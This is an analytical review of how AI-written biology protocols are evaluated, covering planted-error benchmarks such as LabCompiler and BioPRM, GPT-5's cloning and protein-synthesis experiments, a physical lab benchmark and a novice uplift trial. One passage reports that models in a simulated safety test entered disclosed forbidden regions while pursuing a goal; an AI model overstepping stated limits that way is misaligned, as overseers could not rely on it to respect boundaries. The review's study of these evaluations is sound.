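To measure how many errors a check misses, researchers need protocols with known errors. The easiest way to get them is to add errors to correct protocols. BioLP-bench, from 2024, is an early test of this kind. Sivakumar and colleagues describe it as putting a critical mistake into a protocol and measuring whether a model can identify the step responsible. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model must also ignore changes that don't affect the outcome. This requirement is valuable because a checker could otherwise find every fatal error by flagging everything. The four open models in that report scored between 12.5% and 25.0%.

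Models have become much better at answering multiple-choice questions about planted errors. Li and colleagues report results on 108 questions from ProtocolQA, another test from 2024. GPT-4o had answered 53% correctly and people 79%, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83%. The answer options help a model a lot, however, because it only has to recognize the right correction. For LabCompiler, Li and colleagues removed the options and asked models to find the error and rewrite the protocol.

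Their test set has 2,000 protocols with one planted error each, 500 for each of four kinds of error. Experts reviewed a fifth of the protocols. The table shows LabCompiler's results without the extra memory the team added later.

| Planted error | Example | Kind identified | Repair score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | deletes the step that stops a reaction before washing | 80.0% | 39.1 |
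| Ambiguity | "500 µL" becomes "an appropriate amount" | 49.6% | 30.6 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 37 °C becomes 4 °C | 78.8% | 54.0 |
| Contradiction between steps | prepares one number of samples, then uses reagents for another | 59.2% | 64.0 |
| Average | | 66.9% | 46.9 |

For classification, a model only has to choose the right one of the four kinds, so random guessing would score about 25%. For repairs, two model judges give 2 for a complete correction, 1 for a partial correction and 0 if the original error remains or the repair introduces a serious new error. The program converts the average to a 100-point scale. A score of 46.9 means that at most about 47% of the protocols were fully repaired, and fewer if any credit came from partial repairs.

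LabCompiler was good at recognizing that a step was missing but much worse at restoring it. Its low score on ambiguity may be partly unfair, because the scoring rule gives no credit for an unresolved defect. When the text doesn't contain enough evidence to resolve an ambiguity, the system deliberately leaves a question for a human. That is sensible if a protocol asks for "an appropriate amount" of buffer, but a guess of 500 µL would score higher.

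The underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 50.8% and 35.9 by itself, so LabCompiler's repeated cycle of diagnosis, repair and checking made a large difference. LabCompiler's lead over the strongest general models was much smaller. Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9% and 45.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol working inside the coding agent Codex scored 64.2% and 46.8. With a memory of lessons from 400 other planted errors, LabCompiler's scores rose to 77.6% and 54.0.

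Every protocol in this test contains an error, so the results can't show how often LabCompiler would change a correct protocol unnecessarily. A scientist would want to know that before using it. The harmless changes in BioLP-bench address this problem at least partly.

### The audit of the judges

Because the repair score depends on model judges, Li and colleagues had eight blinded biologists with three to five years of experience rescore a 30% sample of the responses using the judges' rubric. Across repairs and the paper's other judged tasks, the difference between the experts' average and the judges' average ranged from −1.6 to +1.8 points.

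The judges were therefore not much too lenient or too strict overall, but similar averages don't establish agreement on individual repairs, and the paper reports no kappa or correlation. The audit also can't settle close rankings. Without its memory, LabCompiler beat Claude Opus 5 by 1.5 points on repair and Codex by 0.2. That order could change if the judges were slightly more lenient toward one system than another, even by no more than the differences found in the audit.

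### Executability as a score

After repairing a protocol, LabCompiler translates the steps into 26 standard actions that don't depend on any particular machine. It groups related actions and assigns each group to one of 45 devices, or to a person if no device is suitable. To test this stage, experts divided 100 protocols into 643 groups and marked 376 as work for a device.

A group counts as executable only if the system assigns it to a device and produces commands that stay within the device's limits. If the device has a simulator, the commands must also pass a simulation. For some devices, the program only compares the commands with a list of permitted actions and values. LabCompiler's executability score was 63.3%, compared with 50.4% for Claude Opus 5, the best general model.

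The average protocol has nearly four device groups, and the success rate per group is 63.3%. If failures were independent, all the device groups would pass in fewer than one protocol in five. Failures probably cluster in difficult protocols, which would make the true share higher.

Passing these checks also doesn't mean that the commands describe the right experiment. Li and colleagues had two model judges separately grade whether the commands preserved the intended actions, conditions and logic. LabCompiler averaged 53.8 out of 100, with a zero for any group that had no working commands. Li and colleagues state that neither score measures what would happen in a laboratory.

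### Labelling one step at a time

BioPRM needs neither robots nor a simulator. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to read a scientist's request and a complete protocol, then estimate the probability that each step is wrong. If a step's probability is above a threshold, the model flags it and chooses one of four error types:

- ACTION: the operation doesn't suit the procedure.
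- OBJECT: the step uses the wrong material.
- PARAMETER: a value or condition is wrong.
- STATE: something that the step depends on hasn't happened or is no longer available.

The training set has 22,423 protocols, about half of which contain an error. They came from SciRecipe (the dataset behind Thoth) and two protocol websites. Language models converted the protocols into steps with actions, objects and parameters, introduced errors into some of them and proposed the labels. Two people with biological expertise independently reviewed the protocols the team had collected itself. Nobody reviewed the SciRecipe protocols again, including the versions with introduced errors.

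BioPRM first learned to predict the labels. In a second training stage, it also learned to give a damaged step a higher error score than the intact version, using pairs of protocols that differed only in one field of that step. This is close to the comparison between the frozen stock reference and version B.

The test covers 2,649 short protocols with 11,701 steps, of which 1,342 are wrong. BioPRM found 70% of the wrong steps, and 85% of the steps it flagged were wrong. The team had removed 628 protocols from the training, validation and test sets, 591 of them because of unresolved doubts in the review, so some of the hardest cases may be missing.

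### How to score 88.5% by finding nothing

Because 10,359 of the 11,701 test steps are correct, a program that calls every step correct is right 88.5% of the time but finds no errors. The table compares this program with several models.

| Checker | Step accuracy | Errors found | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 88.5% | 0% | no flags | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 88.3% | 56.6% | 41.3% | 47.8 |
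| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 55.6% | 35.7% | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 10.5% | 24.3% | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 92.8% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 57.7 |
| BioPRM | 95.2% | 70.3% | 85.0% | 76.9 |

GPT-6 Luna found more than half of the errors, yet its accuracy was slightly lower than that of a program that never flags an error. Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy, although Claude found five times as many errors. F1 is more informative here because it ignores the thousands of correct steps that the model didn't flag.

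BioPRM's lead is large, but the comparison favors it. It was trained on errors from the same process that produced the test, while the general models had to give a one-digit verdict without any special training. Shao and colleagues made sure that no request appeared in both the training and test sets, but did not check whether different requests came from the same source document.

A checker with high accuracy per step can still misjudge at least one step in many protocols. If it is right about 95% of steps and its errors are independent, it has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of judging every step of a 12-step protocol correctly. For a 90-step protocol, the chance is about 1%. The checker would need an accuracy of about 99.6% per step to judge all 12 steps correctly 95% of the time.

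Most of this growth is in false alarms. BioPRM flags 1.6% of correct steps, so a sound 12-step protocol would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, again assuming independence. Adding correct steps doesn't make a single fatal step easier to miss, unless the model is less accurate on longer protocols. That is untested, since BioPRM accepts at most seven steps.

BioPRM also gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. In a test where about half of the protocols were faulty, it flagged 80% of the faulty ones and 9% of the sound ones. If only one in ten protocols were faulty in everyday use, about half of its flags would be false alarms.

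### Which check would catch the frozen stock?

The three systems can catch different faults. The table shows which part of each system could find a given problem, though none is certain to find it.

| Fault | PRISM | LabCompiler | BioPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step uses an undefined well | planning agents | device checks | unlikely |
| Volume is impossible for the equipment | planning agents | device limits | unlikely |
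| Plate is absent or machine is closed | simulator | depends on the device | unlikely |
| No step prepares a needed material | planning agents | text screening | STATE label |
| Two steps contradict each other | planning agents | text screening | step labels |
| Step is feasible but biologically wrong | human reviewer | text screening | step labels |

Most entries in the last three rows rely on a language model's knowledge, so these checks can miss the same errors as a model judge. Only the device checks and the simulator give results that don't depend on how convincing the text is.

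As with BioProAgent, whether LabCompiler rejects version B's storage at 80 °C depends on the limits in the program. Its catalogue includes an incubator that works from 4 to 50 °C, which would rule out the step, and a heater-shaker that works from 25 to 105 °C, which would allow the temperature. The catalogue has no freezer, so the correct instruction to store the tube at −80 °C would go to a person, while the fatal instruction to store it at 80 °C might count as work that a machine can do.

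If someone added a rule that bacterial stocks must stay below −60 °C, the program would reject version B every time. But whoever writes that rule has to know what the bacteria need, because limits taken from the machine's manual can only protect the machine.

In version C, the cells freeze before anyone adds glycerol to protect them. A simulator like PRISM's might stop the run because the tube is missing from the robot's work surface, but the error message wouldn't mention the missing protection. A model could clear the error by adding a command to fetch the tube from the freezer. Since the simulator doesn't model liquids, the robot could then pipette from a block of ice, and the revised protocol would be executable but still wrong. Hsu and colleagues have a researcher review the final protocol partly because repairs to the robot's movements could make the protocol scientifically unsound.

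BioPRM would have to recognize version C as a STATE error, its weakest category. It found and correctly named only 49% of STATE errors, which were also rare in training, making up 198 of the 10,586 matched pairs. Its F1 was 60 for STATE errors and somewhat higher, 66, for PARAMETER errors, which include version B's temperature.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Some planted errors are easy to spot without knowing any biology. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, from a protocol for analysing DNA sequences, the correct step compares the raw readings with a draft of the genome. The damaged version replaces the readings with a second copy of the draft, so the step compares the draft with itself. A language model writing its own protocol would rarely make this mistake.

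Planted errors also tend to leave evidence in the rest of the protocol. If a program changes one temperature in a good protocol, the other steps may still show what the temperature should have been. A model that is wrong about how an experiment works can write steps that all agree with its mistake. Singhal describes answers to real protocol changes that sounded sensible on paper but missed subtle changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Deleting a line or replacing a number is unlikely to produce many such errors.

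The errors in PRISM's tests lend some support to testing with planted errors. Leaving out the command to open a machine or peel off a seal is much like Li and colleagues' missing steps. But the models in PRISM's tests often made the same mistake at two machines. Each of LabCompiler's test protocols has exactly one error, and only 32 of BioPRM's 1,304 faulty protocols have more than one.

Experts can plant more realistic errors. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and made three questions from each. Every question introduces a subtle mistake in carrying out the protocol and describes the failed result. The protocols were not available online, so models couldn't have memorized them. All the models tested in 2025 scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile score for human experts.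 Because the questions describe the failure, they test whether a model can find its cause afterwards rather than whether it can check a protocol before anyone has tried it.

Li and colleagues also collected 259 protocols with natural errors from teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and had experts correct them. Without its memory, LabCompiler identified the kind of error in 54.4% of these, compared with 66.9% of the protocols with planted errors, but its repair score was almost the same (45.8 against 46.9). The memory built from planted errors raised its accuracy on the natural ones to 76.8%, so lessons from planted errors seem to carry over.

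The experts kept only protocols with one main error that they could clearly identify and correct, and all of those errors fit the same four kinds. This makes the natural errors more like the planted ones than they might otherwise be. The natural errors were also made by people, not language models. A more direct test would ask scientists to mark every error and harmless oddity in protocols written by language models, and then count how many of each the checker flags.

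## GPT-5 and a cloning protocol: scoring by laboratory result

A simulator can show that a robot won't push a plate into a closed machine, but only a bench test shows whether the experiment works, because somebody carries out the protocol and measures the result. BioPlanner's single bench test didn't compare its protocol with another. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a much fuller test, run with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard cloning protocol, scientists carried them out, and the results went back to the model.

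Cloning here means joining a gene to a plasmid and getting bacteria to copy it. In the first stage, assembly, enzymes join the pieces of DNA. In the second, transformation, bacteria take up the finished plasmid and grow into colonies that a scientist can count. The team cloned a harmless gene that makes bacteria glow green. The baseline was a commercial assembly kit that many laboratories use in some form.

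### Fifty-seven variants

GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 assembly variants in each of five rounds, and the scientists tested 44 in total. They ran each variant once, compared its colony count with the baseline's, and gave the model the best results before the next round. The prompts stayed the same throughout, and the only other human input was answers to clarifying questions. For transformation, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants in a single batch, and the scientists again tested each once.

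They then retested the eight best assembly variants over a wider range of DNA dilutions. Many of the gains shrank, but one variant from the fifth round performed as well as before. Finally, they ran the best assembly and the best transformation in three independent experiments and sequenced the clones to confirm that they contained the right DNA.

| Protocol | Verified clones from the same amount of DNA |
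|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 |
| New assembly | 2.6 |
| New transformation | 36 |
| Both | 79 |

The new transformation alone made the protocol 36 times as efficient, and the new assembly contributed a further factor of about 2.2. The combined improvement of 79 times is much closer to the product of the two separate gains (about 94) than to their sum (about 39), although OpenAI calls it "additive".

The announcement therefore credits the wrong change when it says that GPT-5 "introduced a novel mechanism that improved cloning efficiency by 79x". The novel mechanism is in the assembly stage, where two added proteins help matching ends of DNA pair, but most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the cells before adding DNA. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, Miles Wang of OpenAI describes the result more carefully, as a novel improvement but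 "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology".

### What a grader would probably have got wrong

Biologists usually consider these cells fragile and avoid the kind of handling that GPT-5 proposed, so an expert or model judge reading the new transformation protocol could reasonably have marked that step as an error. The cells tolerated the handling, and it produced the largest gain in the study.

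The two added proteins would have been just as hard to judge from the text. Each protein alone reduced efficiency below the baseline, but together they raised it 2.6-fold. A grader who knew what each protein did separately would have predicted the wrong result.

A bench test also covers conditions that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as the storage temperature of the frozen *E. coli*.

However, a bench test usually gives one result for the whole protocol, and a good yield doesn't show that every step was right or needed. Version A of the frozen stock spins the cells down first, but even if it worked, we wouldn't know whether the spin helped. A scientist would have to run the protocol without the spin to find out. The cloning team ran controls like this for the two proteins, and the results made it unlikely that the new temperatures or buffers alone explained the gain.

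Doing the same for every step of a 12-step protocol would take 12 more experiments, and their results could still be misleading. If two steps do the same job, the protocol may still work when either one is removed but fail when both are. Testing every pair would take another 66 experiments.

### The best of many proposals

When scientists test many variants once each, the winner is likely to be one that was lucky as well as good. Suppose that none of the 44 assembly variants had any effect, and that repeated measurements of the same reaction typically differ by a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The highest of 44 such measurements will lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the average:

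apparent gain of the best variant = 1.5^2.2 ≈ 2.4

The scientists would then see a 2.4-fold improvement that did not exist. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, but it shows why a single screening result could not have supported the 2.6-fold claim. The three later experiments are much better evidence. Luck is a far less plausible explanation for the 36-fold gain, which would be almost nine standard deviations above the baseline at the same noise level.

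Retesting removes this bias only if the scientists leave the original lucky measurement out of the new average. It also comes too late to keep lucky results from influencing the search. OpenAI describes one family of assembly reactions that usually did no better than the others but occasionally gave a very high count. Because the best results went back to GPT-5, one such "jackpot" could lead the model to propose more reactions of the same kind.

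The number of repeats needed depends on the claim. For the claim that a protocol works at all, three successes in three attempts are weak evidence, because a protocol that works only 37% of the time would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, ten successes in ten attempts would rule out any success rate below about 74%.

Repeats should also differ in whatever might affect the result. Four wells on one plate share reagents, a batch of cells and any mistake in preparing them. They show how precise the measurement is, but they provide little evidence about whether the protocol will work again with new reagents and cells.

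### Other hands and silent repairs

A protocol may work in one laboratory because of that laboratory's reagents, equipment or staff. OpenAI suspects that its unstable assembly reactions were especially sensitive to the condition of the cells and to how people handled the DNA afterwards.

As a partial check, the cloning team had a robot and human scientists run the baseline and the best assembly variant from the first round. The improvement was similar, at 2.39-fold for the humans and 2.13-fold for the robot, even though the robot's colony counts were about ten times lower. This is a good reason to run a baseline alongside the new protocol each time, because anything that affects both equally cancels out in the ratio. The robot did not test the final protocol, and Red Queen Bio helped build the robot, so this was not an independent bench replication.

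Skilled staff can also make a bad protocol look good. If they supply a missing minus sign out of habit, the cells' survival will count as a success for the written protocol. OpenAI's account contains no log of how closely the scientists followed GPT-5's instructions. A robot follows instructions more literally, but automation doesn't keep people out of the experiment. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that run around the clock and still depend on people to fix problems.

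Equipment can introduce errors that look like faults in the protocol. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) reports that one channel of a robot's eight-channel pipette appeared to deliver 28.6% too little dye. The agent had mixed the dye using the other seven channels, and liquid left inside them raised the volumes they delivered by 41%. When the agent left a different channel dry, the deficit moved to that channel. Without this test, a scientist might have blamed the recipe in the eighth well.

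### A fair test of the frozen stock

To test whether a model's new protocol for freezing *E. coli* works, a laboratory needs at least four tubes, all handled by the same person on the same day.

| Tube | What it is for |
|---|---|
| New protocol | The test itself |
| Reference protocol | Positive control: if these cells die too, the fault may lie with the materials, equipment or operator |
| Reference without glycerol | Negative control: if these cells survive equally well, the test can't detect missing protection |
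| Broth without bacteria | Contamination control: nothing should grow |

The positive control matters even more when the operator is a novice, who may fail with a perfectly good protocol.

The team should write down what will count as success before starting. For example, the new protocol might have to preserve at least half as many living cells as the reference after six months, in each of three separate repeats. Otherwise, a team that finds a few colonies can decide afterwards that a few were enough.

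The operator should follow the text literally, even storing a tube in an oven if the protocol says 80 °C instead of −80 °C. If a step is impossible, unsafe or ambiguous, the operator should stop and record what is missing. The laboratory can then repeat the test, allowing ordinary repairs and logging each one. The first test measures the text as written, and the second measures how useful it is to a skilled scientist.

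Someone other than the person counting colonies should replace the labels on the tubes with codes beforehand. Counting takes some judgment when colonies are tiny or touch each other, and a person who hopes the new protocol works may resolve doubtful cases in its favor. OpenAI does not report using this kind of blinding, which would hardly have changed the 36-fold gain in the cloning experiment but could matter for the 2.6-fold one.

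A language model could count the colonies, but its accuracy needs checking too. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in reading raw laboratory results. In one task, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, GPT-6 Astra missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. Samples with known answers can reveal such errors. In the dye experiments, for instance, an automated system prepared mixtures whose concentrations the agent didn't know.

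Finally, a second laboratory should repeat the test with its own reagents, working only from the written protocol. If its scientists have to ask the first laboratory for advice, that advice should be added to the protocol.

### From one protein to twelve others

The 79-fold gain came from one gene, one plasmid and one cloning setup, so it is weak evidence of how the changes would work elsewhere. A February 2026 project by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, tested transfer more directly. The researchers connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-open cells.

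GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, while Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots. The experiment therefore scored recipes rather than complete protocols. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could estimate the yield from its brightness. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four wells per recipe, plus positive and negative controls and purified protein samples for calibration.

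The best of more than 36,000 recipes tried over six months made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the previous best recipe, which came from another research group. But Smith and colleagues took the older recipe's cost and yield from that group's publication and did not report running it alongside their own.

Ginkgo improved its cell extract and DNA partway through the project. Based on the published figures, a liter of the new mixture costs about $1,283, or 23% less than the older one, and the rest of the saving comes from a 27% higher yield. If the better extract and DNA caused the higher yield, the new recipe accounts for only about a 23% saving. Running both recipes with the same materials would have shown how much of the higher yield came from the recipe.

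GPT-5 also gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the other group's paper in the same round that introduced the improved materials. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that this makes the gains hard to attribute. Staff had also intervened earlier, when identical wells on a plate sometimes varied by more than 40%. They changed several stock solutions, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.

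Changing the container reduced some recipes' yields more than others. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per liter in small tubes but only 0.29 in the wells of a 384-well plate. Another had the same yield in tubes and made 0.72 in the wells, though with wide variation. Smith and colleagues think differences in oxygen are the likely cause. A laboratory that tested only in plates might therefore reject the recipe that works best in tubes.

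The team tried one recipe on twelve more proteins to test whether it would transfer. Six were visible on a gel, a standard way of separating and staining proteins. A second method detected nine, including at least three that were not visible on the gel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that wider use still needs to be shown.

The twelve-protein test also used a recipe costing $466 per gram, not the $422 recipe behind the headline result. No comparison with the older recipe was reported, and that recipe might have produced more of the twelve proteins or fewer. The test therefore shows that the new recipe can make some other proteins, but not whether it makes them more cheaply than the older one.

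The project also provided a small test of scoring designs without running them. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, graded GPT-5's designs before the team chose which to run. Some of the best recipes came from designs with high grades and others from designs with low grades. Smith and colleagues do not consider this result conclusive, but it gives little reason to trust the grades.

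A program also checked that each design was valid and that the robots could execute it. Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed in the six main rounds had fundamental flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two of the ingredients GPT-5 had chosen, the sugars glucose and ribose. The robots carried out the design without trouble, but it produced no protein.

### AI Scientists' Last Exam

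Ginkgo's laboratory tested one model on one problem. To compare models, researchers need repeated access to the same physical test. AI Scientists' Last Exam, released in November 2026, is an attempt to provide this. Four universities in Australia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States led the work with a start-up, and their paper, *AI Scientists' Last Exam*, is in the project's public GitHub repository. *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article from 机器之心, another Chinese technology outlet, reports that it took nine months to get the whole system working.

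In this benchmark, a model sends decisions, such as how much of each liquid to mix, through a shared interface to automated equipment. The equipment carries them out and returns measurements, and the model then decides what to try next. The benchmark doesn't score written protocols. The tasks include matching a color, adjusting a mixture that is sensitive to acidity, pipetting thick resins and working out a substance's acidity constants from its spectra. The team chose them partly because they are cheap, fast and easy to repeat. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) uses a similar task, in which a robot mixes three dyes and water to match a target.

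Seven models took part in 4,079 physical experiments at two automated sites. Among the models that completed every part, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 41.19 out of 100. In most optimization tasks, a model had 12 rounds to reach its target. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 attempts in Sydney met the strict standard, while 15 did so on the corresponding task in Singapore. With eight ingredients, none of 54 attempts succeeded.

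The difference between Sydney and Singapore is a good reason to use more than one site. If the two tasks were equally difficult, a benchmark run only in Singapore would have made the models look several times as capable as one run only in Sydney. The shared interface makes it easier to repeat a test elsewhere, but the equipment can still differ between sites.

Simulated results did not predict physical ones well. DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimization in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. Measurement noise and imperfect pipetting probably explain part of the gap, although the two scores may not cover exactly the same tasks.

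In some attempts, the team secretly introduced a pipetting error partway through. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 attempts where the error took effect. Gemini had the best optimization score but did not recover in any of its three attempts. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed, but it kept combining data from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of discrepancy but dismissed it as noise.

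No model passed the full safety standard, which required reaching the target without once entering a forbidden region. The team ran this test in simulation with artificial regions, such as ranges of color values that it had labeled unsafe and disclosed beforehand. The result shows that the models did not reliably obey a stated limit while pursuing a goal, but it isn't evidence that they caused accidents with real equipment. Safety is one of the benchmark's four parts, so the overall score does not measure physical performance alone.

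*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) replaces the laboratory in each of its 52 tasks with an AI agent that uses real records to calculate what an experiment would have shown. Models can therefore design their own experiments without waiting for equipment, and the agent almost always answers repeated requests consistently. But its answers can be only as good as the records. If nobody has tried handling fragile cells roughly, the simulation can't show that they tolerate it.

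### The cost of a score

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that a program can often check a proposed solution in mathematics immediately and at almost no cost, while laboratory tests in biology are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. The published figures allow a rough comparison of how long different scores take to obtain.

| Score | Time | Reported or estimated cost |
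|---|---|---|
| Expert grades a recipe in AlchemyBench | 23 minutes | Unpaid work |
| One experiment in AI Scientists' Last Exam | About 11 machine minutes | Not reported |
| Ginkgo's protein recipes | About 200 recipes a day | About 3 cents of ingredients per well |
| A round of 8 to 10 cloning variants | 1 to 2 days | Not reported |

The time for AI Scientists' Last Exam is its 46,626 machine minutes divided by the number of experiments. By this average, a robot mixes and measures a colored solution faster than an expert reads a recipe, mainly because the team chose quick experiments. The 3 cents for Ginkgo is the cost of 20 microliters of the best mixture, excluding the plates, the robots and the people who kept them running.

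None of these experiments needed a long wait, but testing a frozen stock properly takes months, even if a robot fills the tube quickly. Models can produce proposals much faster than that. On LabBench, where agents choose a laboratory's next experiment, Reilly and colleagues recorded a median of 5 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 35 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between proposing and testing is even larger in protein design. 机器之心 cites a project in which Claude produced 318,000 designs in 64 hours. Only 211 reached a laboratory, and 17 met the standard the researchers had set in advance.

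## The Active Site trial: telling a wrong protocol from a failed attempt

Trained scientists carried out GPT-5's cloning variants, so a poor result was probably due to the variant. When beginners do the work, a failure is much harder to interpret, because their mistakes could have caused it just as easily as a flaw in the protocol.

The largest experiment of this kind took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks. Participants were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76).

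### Goals without instructions

The tasks covered pipetting, growing cells, cloning, a production step and a measurement. Together they modeled work that could be misused, but with low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and do the work without help. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

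A participant's result depended on what they asked, what the model answered, how they understood the answer and how well they worked at the bench, so the trial did not score protocols in isolation.

Each task had a standard for success and an easier milestone. For cell culture, success meant keeping cells growing through three rounds, with at least 70% alive after the first and 85% after each of the others. One round above 70% was enough for the milestone. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the staff who measured them didn't know who had used a model.

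Hong and colleagues preregistered their main outcome, which was succeeding at cell culture, cloning and production. Only nine people succeeded at all three.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
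| Measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Main outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The interval for the main outcome is so wide that the trial could not distinguish between the models cutting the success rate to a quarter and more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two participants could change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

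Nearly everyone had expected more successes. The team planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 forecasters and specialists surveyed beforehand predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

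Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead on a series of steps.

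### What the trial's authors concluded

Hong and colleagues concluded that models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase how often novices finished complex procedures, though the models may have helped modestly. They also saw a gap between results on written tests and results in the laboratory. In a post on lessons from the trial, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

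One possible reason for the gap is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some techniques better than text. They also reported that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents in the cloning task.

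In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis proposes asking what an evaluation like this one measured and which claims that supports. This trial measured how often novices with access to models succeeded. It supports a claim about that combination of people and models, but the success rates alone can't show whether the models' instructions would have worked for more skilled people.

### From 56 to 29

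Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out. Their study, a joint project of the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, concentrated on the part of the cloning task in which participants had to choose a combination of materials and a method before starting at the bench. They could make this choice entirely on a computer, where a language model should be most useful.

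The original coding recorded whether a participant had requested the correct materials. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested something, and the coding counted 56 of them as correct. Of those 56, 12 went on to succeed, so the other 44 appeared to have started with what they needed and then failed at the bench.

Many of the 56, however, had requested several options, only some of which were correct. The label "requested the correct materials" was accurate, but it did not record which materials they had used. Rodriguez and colleagues looked up what each participant had used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used a wrong combination, including the four whom the original coding had already counted as wrong. Another four had the right materials but the wrong method.

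| Participants with access to models | Original coding | Notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong materials | 4 | 27 |
| Right materials, wrong method | not separated | 4 |
| No error found in the plan, but no success | 44 | 17 |
| Success | 12 | 12 |

The apparent success rate at the hands-on step depends on how many people had a plan that could have worked:

original coding: 12 / 56 = 21%

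notebooks: 12 / 29 = 41%

The number of successful experiments is the same, since only the denominator changed, but the explanation for the failures is quite different. In the original coding, 4 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had the wrong materials, and the other 44 seemed to have had trouble at the bench. Based on the notebooks, 31 of the 48 failed because their plan couldn't have worked, whatever their skill. Much of the blame therefore shifts from the novices' lab work to the advice they were using.

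### Limits of the new count

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%", and they are right to be cautious, because the 31 people with an unworkable plan might have failed anyway. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful or better at spotting a bad answer, and the same qualities would help at the bench. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished. If none of the 31 had the necessary skill, the number would have stayed at 12. We can't tell from the notebooks which number in this range is right. The 41% rate is also imprecise, because 12 successes out of 29 are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 59%.

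Using only the last attempt can also obscure why someone failed. Someone might begin with the right materials, ruin the experiment through poor technique, blame the plan and switch to a worse one. Under the new count, this would be classed as a failure caused by wrong materials. Coding every attempt would show how often this happened.

A participant may also make a wrong choice because they left out information the model needed, or because they misread or ignored a good answer. The conversations help distinguish these cases from bad advice because they record what the model recommended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had seen the same problem, so the two teams disagree less about the facts than about how much of the low success rate the models' mistakes explain.

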